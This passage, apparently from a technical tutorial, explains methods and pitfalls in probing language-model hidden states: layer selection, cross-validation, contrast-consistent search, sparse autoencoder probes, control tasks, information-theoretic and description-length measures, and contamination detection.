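If the labels are coin flips, every probe's true accuracy is 50%. With 100 test examples, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of five points. The highest of 32 independent measurements averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who picks the best of 32 layers would report about 60% for a property that doesn't exist. With 1,000 test examples, the figure would be about 53%. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, but it grows if the search also covers three token positions and ten penalties, which brings the number of probes to 960.

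The remedy is to make all choices on separate validation data. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the examples into five parts, called folds, holds one out for testing, and splits the other four into a training set and a validation set. The researcher fits a probe for every combination of layer and penalty on the training set, keeps the combination with the highest validation AUROC, refits the probe on all four folds, and tests it once on the held-out fold. The researcher repeats this with each of the other folds held out and averages the five scores. The selected layer may differ between repetitions, so the average measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than a single probe.

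This takes more computation and leaves fewer examples for fitting. A single split is simpler. When Kantamneni and colleagues have more than 128 examples, they fit each probe on 80% of them, choose the penalty by AUROC on the other 20%, and then evaluate it on a separate test set. They warn against selecting methods by test score, but acknowledge using test scores to choose some of their own options.

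### Which layers read best

Fixing the layer in advance avoids the search, but it requires knowing where probes tend to work. The last layer is often a poor choice. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared all layers of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some earlier layer did better than the last, by 2% to 16% on average. With so many layers to compare, an earlier one would often beat the last by chance, but chance would not explain why the best layers were so often near the middle.

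Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on language and image models, comparing positions within each layer as well as different layers. For language models, they proposed always probing 60% of the way through the layers, at the normalisation step just before the MLP. On average, this gave 86% of the improvement over the last layer that the best position in hindsight would have given. They proposed this position after seeing which ones did well, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also averaged over all text tokens, so the rule may not carry over to probes that read a single token.

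The best layer also depends on the model and the property. For probes that predict correctness, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the best layer is at the end of the network in the small GPT-2 models and at 46–75% of the depth in larger models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, a probe separating refusals from wrong answers worked best at the deepest layer, while a correctness probe worked best near the middle.

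Often many layers perform about equally well. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.83 to 0.87 throughout layers 36 to 76 of a 70-billion-parameter model. For one of the properties in the Qwen3 experiment, the range of layers within one standard deviation of the peak covered nearly the whole network. In such cases, the range is more informative than the single best layer.

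A high validation score can also lead to choosing the wrong layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero. The probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements only from the middle layers on. If the validation set contains only affirmative statements, layer 4 will look as good as layer 16, so the set needs to include the kinds of statements the probe will be used on.

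These results also suggest that the two directions that Bürger and colleagues proposed, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation, describe only one stage of the model's processing. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. For arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52", truth became readable only in later layers, presumably because the model first has to compute the sum.

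### The difference of means

A probe direction doesn't have to come from an iterative search. The simplest alternative is to subtract the average negative state $\mu_-$ from the average positive state $\mu_+$ and put the threshold halfway between them:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-, \qquad s = w \cdot h - w \cdot \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}.$$

Suppose the hidden states have two components. Two true statements give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and two false ones give (0, 1) and (2, 3). The average is (3, 1) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so the direction, which is the difference between them, is (2, −1). The midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5), and its dot product with the direction is the threshold, 2 × 2 − 1.5 = 2.5. A new state (3, 2) gives 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, so its score is 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

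The logistic function turns 1.5 into 0.82, but this doesn't mean the statement has an 82% chance of being true, because nothing in the calculation matched the size of the scores to how often such statements are true. The direction (4, −2) with a threshold of 5 would classify every state the same way but give the new state a score of 3 and a "probability" of 0.95. Logistic regression does fit the size of its scores to the labels, but the penalty shrinks them, and the fit may not hold on data unlike the training data. Before treating such a number as a probability, one has to check its calibration, which is how well it agrees with observed frequencies.

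The difference of means has no penalty to tune and is hard to overfit. But it ignores how the components vary within each class, so a component that varies widely for unrelated reasons can get a large weight even when the difference in its averages is small relative to that variation. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that the difference of means did reasonably well at separating true from false statements, though logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were more accurate.

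### Fitting a direction without labels

All of these methods need labels, which are hard to get when nobody knows the right answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with the constraint that exactly one of "yes" and "no" is the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

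CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher saves a hidden state for each version. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so the next step subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No", and the fitting minimises the average over all pairs of

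$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could make this term zero by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. With $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

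Swapping the two values also gives 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one, which reintroduces a small amount of label information. They also described a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets and six models. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five of the models, excluding the sixth because it had trained on most of the datasets. The five models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment for any bias towards one answer, and logistic regression with labels averaged 83.7%. The paper also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, which were meant to mislead the models. These prompts clearly affected only one model.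 The accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This seemed to show that CCS could recover correct answers from a model's hidden states even when the model's output was wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides knowledge can minimize the loss. For example, a probe could output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every pair, although the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true. The same holds for any property that divides the questions into two groups. They note that the proof shows only that such probes exist. The probes may not be linear, and fitting may not find them.

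Their experiments show that CCS sometimes finds a feature other than the intended one. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and fitted CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, to hidden states from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

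Farquhar and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind find whatever feature is most prominent. They got similar results by applying principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation and doesn't use consistency, to the differences between paired states. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the normalisation step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two versions but doesn't ensure that the next most prominent one is knowledge. A researcher therefore needs some labels to check what CCS has found, and could use those labels to fit an ordinary probe.

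### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe might work better with more elaborate inputs, such as features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands or more, many of which people can interpret. If one feature stands for "Italy", a probe for Italian topics should need few others.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the autoencoder features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They then used validation scores to choose a method from each of two sets and compared the results. The first set contained five standard methods applied to the hidden states, including logistic regression and small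 neural networks. The second set added the sparse autoencoder probes.

With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. Having the extra option also gave no average benefit when examples were few or classes were unequal. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, the sparse autoencoder probes did no better when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French.

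An earlier result favoring sparse autoencoder probes may have come from a weak comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues let these probes use every token, the probes beat last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks in a sample of 60. The figure fell to 8.7% once ordinary probes could also use every token, through the formula with $q$ and $v$. Another group reported an advantage on safety-related data with a different set-up, but compared only against single-token probes.

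### What drives a correctness probe

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied correctness probes, which predict whether a model's answer is right, by varying their components one at a time. They used about 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets: three short-answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), two yes-or-no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and two multiple-choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). Five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered the questions.

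The 19 feature sets compared as probe inputs came from hidden states, output probabilities, attention patterns or combinations of these. Plain hidden states were among the best, with an AUROC of 0.828 when averaged over the answer's tokens and all layers, 0.819 for the last token at the last layer, and 0.809 when the averages from every layer were joined into one vector. The lookback ratio, which measures how much attention goes to the prompt compared with the answer written so far, scored 0.824. The average probability of the model's most likely token scored only 0.572. Each dataset had only about 200 test questions, so the small differences among the top scores mean little.

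On Qwen-3-8B, small neural networks improved on linear probes mainly when the input was weak, such as a single number. With hidden states as input, they added little, and they generally did worse on new datasets, perhaps because they had memorised peculiarities of the training data.

Fitting a probe for one dataset required few labels. Performance rose quickly up to about 128 to 256 labelled answers and only modestly after that. This finding does not extend to showing that one probe is better than another.

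The prompt also affected the probes. Asking for the answer alone usually gave the best ones. On the multiple-choice datasets, asking for one sentence of reasoning first generally gave the worst, and step-by-step reasoning recovered part of the loss. On a set of mathematics problems, however, reasoning improved both Gemma-3-12B's answers and the probes. Srey and colleagues suggest that reasoning text may dilute the relevant hidden states, but averaging over only the reasoning or only the answer gave mixed results.

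They also compared three sources of labels for the short-answer questions. ROUGE counts words shared with the reference answer, AlignScore uses a trained model to compare meanings, and the third method uses another language model to judge the answer. Probes trained on the judge's labels scored highest, as would be expected if the judge also supplied the test labels. A check against a person's labels supports the ranking. On 100 SciQ answers, the judge agreed with the person 94% of the time, AlignScore 60% and the main version of ROUGE 55%. A judge still needs checking on each new kind of text, because the same judge later marked every claim in a sample about books as true.

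Probe performance fell most when the kind of question changed. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B when the training and test questions came from different datasets.

| Input to the probe | Same kind of question | Different kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden state, average over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and last layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
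| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average probability of the most likely token | 0.585 | 0.571 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third measures how spread out the output probabilities are. Internal variance performed best here, but the ranking of the features changed considerably with Gemma-3-12B, so it isn't a safe default.

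In a harder test, the models wrote freely about people, books, cities and other subjects, and the probes scored individual claims. For Qwen-3-8B, a linear probe on the last hidden state, trained on 256 claims from biographies, had an AUROC of 0.78 on biographies of the same type and averaged 0.62 over eight other sets of texts. Scoring claims by the spread of the model's output probabilities, which needs no training, gave an average of 0.68 on those eight. Probes trained on the seven question datasets did about as well overall as training-free methods, and neither was consistently better across models and subjects. Srey and colleagues also fed the finished claims to a different model and probed that model instead. This sometimes worked as well as probing the model that wrote them, so these probes may partly detect features of the claim's text.

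## Whether the probe or the model did the work

A probe is itself trained, so high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned from the labels rather than what the model computed. For hidden states with 4,096 components, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Suppose we have 2,000 labelled examples and want the probe to output exactly 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. Each example gives one linear equation, $w \cdot h_i + b = \pm 1$, so there are 2,000 equations in 4,097 unknowns. These have a solution for any labels, provided the hidden states are in general position, meaning that none lies on the flat surface through the others. The probe can then fit all $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, so its accuracy on the training examples is no evidence about the model.

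The same thing happens on a sheet of paper. Three points that aren't on one line can carry yes-or-no labels in eight ways, and a straight line can separate yes from no in all eight. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can separate 14 of them. Thomas Cover proved the general rule in 1965. For $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the number of labellings that a linear probe can fit is

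$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

This count includes all $2^n$ labellings when $n$ is at most $d+1$, and half of them when $n = 2(d+1)$. A probe with 4,096 weights can therefore fit any labels on 4,097 examples and half of all labellings of 8,194.

Testing on held-out examples exposes a probe that has merely fitted random labels, since it will be right about half the time on new ones. But a probe can still succeed by memorising if the same items appear in both training and testing. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the probe classifies each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. A word's hidden state usually still indicates which word it is, so the probe could learn from the training labels that "of" is a preposition and "company" a noun, and then tag new sentences well. It would have learned the grammar from the labels and used the model's hidden states only to identify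 the words.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising words. They used newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags, and hidden states from ELMo, a language model from 2018 with a layer of context-free word vectors and two recurrent layers above it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. List every distinct word in the data.
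2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the frequencies of the real tags. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Give this tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.
4. Fit a new probe of the same design to the same hidden states and the random tags.
5. Subtract its accuracy on held-out sentences from the accuracy of the original probe. The difference is called selectivity.

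Because the tags are random, knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict them. A probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. The task is learnable because each word keeps the same tag every time it occurs. The best possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus some correct guesses by chance on the rest.

The table shows results for the first recurrent layer. The networks have 1,000 units in each hidden layer unless the table lists another number.

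| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

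The linear probe and the network with one hidden layer differ by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the control tags. The network's extra flexibility served almost entirely to memorize the arbitrary control tags. The linear probe also memorized 71.2% of them.

Control accuracy measures how much the probe could memorise, but it doesn't show that the probe memorised anything when it had real tags to learn. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore can't be read as the part of the 97.2 score that is due to the model. Low selectivity means only that memorising remains a possible explanation of the high score.

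### Restricting the probe

Hewitt and Liang also tried to make probes more selective by limiting them. Limiting their rank worked best for tagging. An ordinary linear probe computes each of the 45 tag scores from all components of the hidden state. A probe of rank 10 first reduces the hidden state to ten weighted sums, then computes all the tag scores from those. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and 7.2 on the control tags. Shrinking the neural-network probe's hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by 0.1 and 12.2 points. Ten numbers are evidently enough to predict the real tags but not a long list of arbitrary ones.

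Dropout, which sets a random part of a probe's inputs to zero at each training step, was the most popular restriction at the time. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective but both neural-network probes slightly less so. People use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe can memorise a control task heavily without producing that gap, because the memorised words reappear in the test sentences. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging. Training on a tenth or a hundredth of the sentences raised selectivity, because the real tags took fewer examples to learn than the random ones.

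Weight decay, which works like the L2 penalty on large weights, improved selectivity at the right strength. The effect was clearest on a second task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word is randomly assigned to attach always to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real task and 93.0 on the control. Weight decay lowered these scores to 90.5 and 84.3. Even among probes tuned for selectivity, the most accurate was still a network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that some information about sentence structure was present in a form that their simplest probe, a bilinear one, could not extract.

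### Comparing layers, and comparing with an untrained model

Several earlier studies ranked ELMo's first recurrent layer above its second because probes tagged words more accurately from the first, but the second ranks higher by selectivity. The control figures in this table are calculated from the accuracies and selectivities that Hewitt and Liang report.

| Hidden states from | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real | One hidden layer: selectivity |
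|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| First trained layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Second trained layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer leads by 0.6 points in accuracy, but the second leads by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, and that probes exploit this. The reversal makes the 0.6-point lead poor evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better, though it doesn't prove that the second layer does.

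The top row is an untrained-model baseline. The researcher replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones, keeping the same architecture, then extracts hidden states from the same texts and fits the same kind of probe. The probe's performance on this baseline comes from the architecture, the input and the labels. The difference in probe performance between the trained and untrained models therefore estimates what the learned parameters contributed.

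A network probe for parts of speech presumably used something the model had learned in the second trained layer, even though it did slightly better on the untrained layers. The control scores show that word identity was much easier to read from the untrained layers. The probe on the second trained layer had less of this information to rely on, yet it reached nearly the same accuracy.

What a random baseline measures depends on which parameters it randomises. Hewitt and Liang put random layers on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, so their baseline removes only what the recurrent layers had learned. Randomising the word vectors too would test the effect of training more broadly. The gap between trained and untrained layers also depends on the property being probed. For grammatical dependencies, which require context, a bilinear probe scored 79.9 on the untrained layers and 89.7 on the first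 trained one, a far larger gap than for tags.

The amount of training data also affects how much of the work the probe does. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that untrained recurrent networks almost matched trained ones on tagging, but fell well behind when the probe had fewer training examples. With enough labels, the probe could make up for what the untrained network lacked. It also helps to choose the probe's regularization penalty separately for each model and to repeat the random initialization, because random layers can produce hidden states on a very different scale.

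### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that probes should be simple. They start from the claim that probing is meant to find out how much information a hidden state carries about a label. The standard measure is mutual information. If $T$ is the label and $R$ the hidden state, it is

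$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

the uncertainty about the label before one knows the hidden state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For the part-of-speech tags in their English data, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an estimate. Its cross-entropy $H_q$ is the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the correct label. This always exceeds the true value by the probe's own error:

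$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \text{(average divergence of the probe from the true probabilities)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ is at most the true information, leaving aside sampling error in the test data. The best English probe on BERT had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so the hidden states carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits. A weaker probe would have a higher cross-entropy, so it would give a lower, less accurate figure. On this view, researchers should always use the strongest probe available, and there is "no difference" between learning a task and finding it in the hidden states.

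The second half of the argument is more damaging. Suppose that no two texts produce the same hidden states. This is a mild assumption, since there are only countably many texts and a continuum of possible vectors, although it ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer. One could then in principle recover the text $S$ from the hidden states $R$. The data processing inequality then applies in both directions:

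$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R) \ge I(T;S).$$

The first step holds because the model computes $R$ from $S$, and the second because one could compute $S$ from $R$. The two quantities are therefore equal, so the hidden states contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does.

The same reasoning applies to every layer, and to a network with random weights if it represents different texts differently. A perfect probe would return the same number for every such layer and network. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model.

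They also compared BERT's hidden states with a simpler input. For this they introduced control functions, which remove something from the hidden state and let the researcher measure how much information goes with it. Their control function keeps only the word's identity, in the form of a fastText vector, a fixed vector that is the same in every context. The gain is

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)),$$

where $c(R)$ is the hidden state after the control function. They estimated it for 11 languages, training 50 networks for each estimate and keeping the best on validation data. For part-of-speech tags, BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the initial uncertainty. For grammatical dependency labels it was ahead in all 11, by at most 12.2%.

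In the other six languages, the estimated gain for tags was negative. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fixed vectors left 0.23. The true gain cannot be negative, because the hidden state determines the word and the word determines its fixed vector. The best of 50 multi-layer networks had therefore failed to extract information that was certainly there. Pimentel and colleagues recognise the difficulty and urge researchers to define precisely what makes information easy to extract. The negative gains seem to me the best reason not to use their theorem as a guide to practice, since it describes probes that nobody can train.

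Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Real words are often ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but in a control task each word has only one tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the probes' errors. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their network probe often mistook names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plural proper nouns, and that the linear probe did so less often. They suspected that the network probe was combining separate cues for "name" and "plural" into a distinction the model itself didn't make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network probe was more accurate overall, so the linear probe misrepresents the hidden states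 more often. This reply works only if the aim is to estimate the total information in the hidden states.

The dispute may matter little in practice. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) compared control tasks with control functions. According to Belinkov, they found the two criteria almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

### Information for a limited reader

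One reply to the theorem is to measure only the information that a particular kind of reader can use. Pimentel and colleagues mention a possible precedent, a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues called *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. Its definition begins with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers, for example all linear probes. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R),$$

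where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any permitted reader can reach with the hidden state, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ the lowest it can reach without it. If every possible function is permitted, this becomes ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a hidden state has two components, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is "yes" if the components are equal. The hidden state then determines the label completely, so the mutual information between them is 1 bit. But neither component alone predicts the label, so the best linear probe sets both weights to zero and gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 every time. The usable information for linear probes is therefore zero. If the next layer adds a third component, the product of the first two, a linear probe can read the label from it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit while the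 mutual information stays the same.

This explains why layers can differ even though they contain the same information, which is how Alain and Bengio understood their probes. It also makes the restriction to linear probes part of the question researchers are asking, rather than a defect of the probe. They still have to choose $\mathcal{V}$, though, and if it contains only linear probes, information that only the model's MLPs can extract counts as zero.

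### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Their measure, description length, is the number of bits a sender who has the hidden states and the labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver who has only the hidden states. The message can be short if the hidden states make the labels easy to predict, but it gets longer if the probe has to memorise many exceptions.

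One version, the variational code, includes the cost of transmitting the probe's weights. The online code avoids sending any weights. Both sides agree in advance on a type of probe, a training procedure and an order for the examples. The sender transmits the first block of labels without any help from the hidden states. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

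$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose eight yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks ending at the second, fourth and eighth labels. The first two take one bit each. If a probe trained on those two gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 for each of the next two labels, they take $-2\log_2 0.7 \approx 1.03$ bits together. If a probe trained on the first four gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for each of the last four, they take about 0.61 bits together. The total is 3.64 bits, compared with 8 for sending the labels directly. If the labels were coin flips, no probe could shorten the message on average. A probe that gave each of its guesses a probability of 0.9 and was wrong on two of the last four would need about 6.9 bits for that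 block alone.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo and the tagging tasks of Hewitt and Liang, using a network with two hidden layers. Layer 0 consists of the context-free word vectors, and layer 1 is the first recurrent layer.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, control tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
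| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |

At layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but encoding the control tags takes more than five times as many bits. The network could learn both tasks, but the longer code shows that the control task was much harder.

At layer 0, selectivity is −2.6, meaning the probe is less accurate on the real tags than on the random ones, yet the real tags have a much shorter code. Context-free vectors don't show whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, which limits accuracy on the real tags. Random tags avoid this limit because they never depend on the sentence. Selectivity can therefore be negative because the real task has a lower maximum accuracy, even when the real labels are easier to learn.

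Description length still depends on some of the same choices as selectivity. Belinkov points out that it varies with the probe, the model and the datasets, and that the online code also depends on how one divides the examples into blocks. Belinkov describes two other approaches. One is to report accuracy for a range of probes from simple to complex. The other is to avoid training a probe, for instance by feeding attention weights into a standard parsing algorithm, but the algorithm itself may then account for much of the result.

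### Selectivity in 25 models

Most of this debate concerned older models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, repeated the control-task method on 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in six languages. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the word behind its different forms, such as "walk" for "walked". For the control, they gave each word form a random label. The table shows some of their English results for linear probes at the start, middle and end of the network.

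| Model | Property | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Inflection | 0.934, 0.977, 0.951 | 0.348, 0.556, 0.609 |
| BERT-Base | Lexeme | 0.858, 0.665, 0.507 | 0.094, 0.134, 0.101 |
| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 0.912, 0.974, 0.962 | 0.041, 0.482, 0.497 |
| Llama-3-8B | Lexeme | 0.864, 0.796, 0.749 | −0.003, 0.146, 0.117 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 0.915, 0.966, 0.958 | 0.059, 0.538, 0.523 |
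| Qwen2.5-7B | Lexeme | 0.916, 0.769, 0.781 | −0.006, 0.121, 0.099 |

Inflection stays easy to read at every depth, while the lexeme becomes harder to read in later layers. Linear probes were usually more selective than small neural networks, as with ELMo. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, replacing the linear probe with a network raised accuracy on inflection from 0.974 to 0.977 but lowered selectivity from 0.482 to 0.414. But for inflection in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the network was more selective at all five depths for which Li and Subramani give figures, and the same was true for several models in Turkish.

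The figures also show a weakness of selectivity as a measure of the probe. In Llama-3-8B, selectivity for inflection rises by 0.456 from the start to the end of the network. Higher accuracy on the inflection task accounts for only 0.050 of this. The rest comes from the control task, where accuracy falls from 0.871 to 0.465 although the type of probe stays the same. Control accuracy depends on how easily the probe can identify the word form from the hidden state, which varies by layer. Two layers could therefore represent inflection equally well but differ greatly in selectivity because one also preserves the word's spelling.

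The near-zero selectivity for lexemes in the early layers of the newer models also needs careful interpretation. A word form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a lookup table does well on both the real task and the control. Selectivity would be low even if the model represented lexemes perfectly. Low values are therefore not clear evidence that surface correlations drive the high accuracy, which is how Li and Subramani interpret them. They also acknowledge that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from, so part of the contrast between the two properties may reflect the difficulty of the tasks. Testing the probe on word forms absent from its training data would be more direct. A probe that had only memorised forms would fail, while one that had found something common to "walk" and "walked" could still succeed.

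Li and Subramani also probed copies of two models saved at different stages of training, which extends the untrained-model baseline to partly trained models. The first copy of Pythia-6.9B was saved after one training step, when the parameters were still almost random. Accuracy on inflection was already high in the earliest copies and improved only slightly, while selectivity rose quickly and then levelled off. For lexemes, accuracy fell during training while selectivity slowly rose. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that training had done little for inflection and had harmed the representation of lexemes.

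### Properties of whole sentences

Control tasks work for words because the same words appear in both the training and the test data. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of sentences. Most of the properties that interest safety researchers, such as whether a statement is true, are properties of sentences. If each statement gets its own random label and no statement appears in both the training and the test data, every probe will score about 50% on the control, however much it can memorize. Selectivity is then just accuracy minus about 50 points, so it provides no information beyond accuracy.

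A useful control has to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the city in a dataset of statements about cities. If each city is randomly assigned "true" or "false" and a probe can predict these labels for new statements about the same cities, the probe can identify cities and remember a label for each. The same kind of memorising might also help it predict the real labels, for example if most of the training statements about one city happen to be true. Splitting the data by city removes this shortcut, so for sentences a split by group serves much the same purpose as a control task does for words.

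Random labels for individual statements are still useful for checking the procedure. The researcher shuffles the labels perhaps 100 times, each time repeating everything, including the search for the best layer and penalty. If the scores average well above 50%, information from the test set is leaking into the fitting or the selection.

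## Whether the text or the model's own output already gives the answer

A probe can pass a control task and do well on held-out examples without revealing anything about the inside of the model. Control tasks only test whether the probe could have memorised its labels. Another classifier might still predict the same labels without any hidden states, for instance from the wording of the prompt or from the model's output probabilities.

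Attempts to detect benchmark contamination illustrate the problem. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. Some researchers have fitted probes to separate texts in a model's training data from texts outside it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that the two sets often come from before and after a certain date, so they also differ in topic and style. On such sets, classifiers that never query the model score highly too. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this, because topic and style predict the real labels but not the shuffled ones. One probing method that Braun discusses had an AUROC of 0.698 on Wikipedia texts split by date. The same method scored only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, where both sets came from the same dataset.

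Braun therefore asks for two sets that nobody could tell apart by their text alone. Randomly choosing which items go into the training data achieves this, but only the people who train the model can do that. Braun also tried to estimate and correct for how well surface features separate the sets. The corrected test found no contamination, even in models known to be contaminated. One result was significant at first (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

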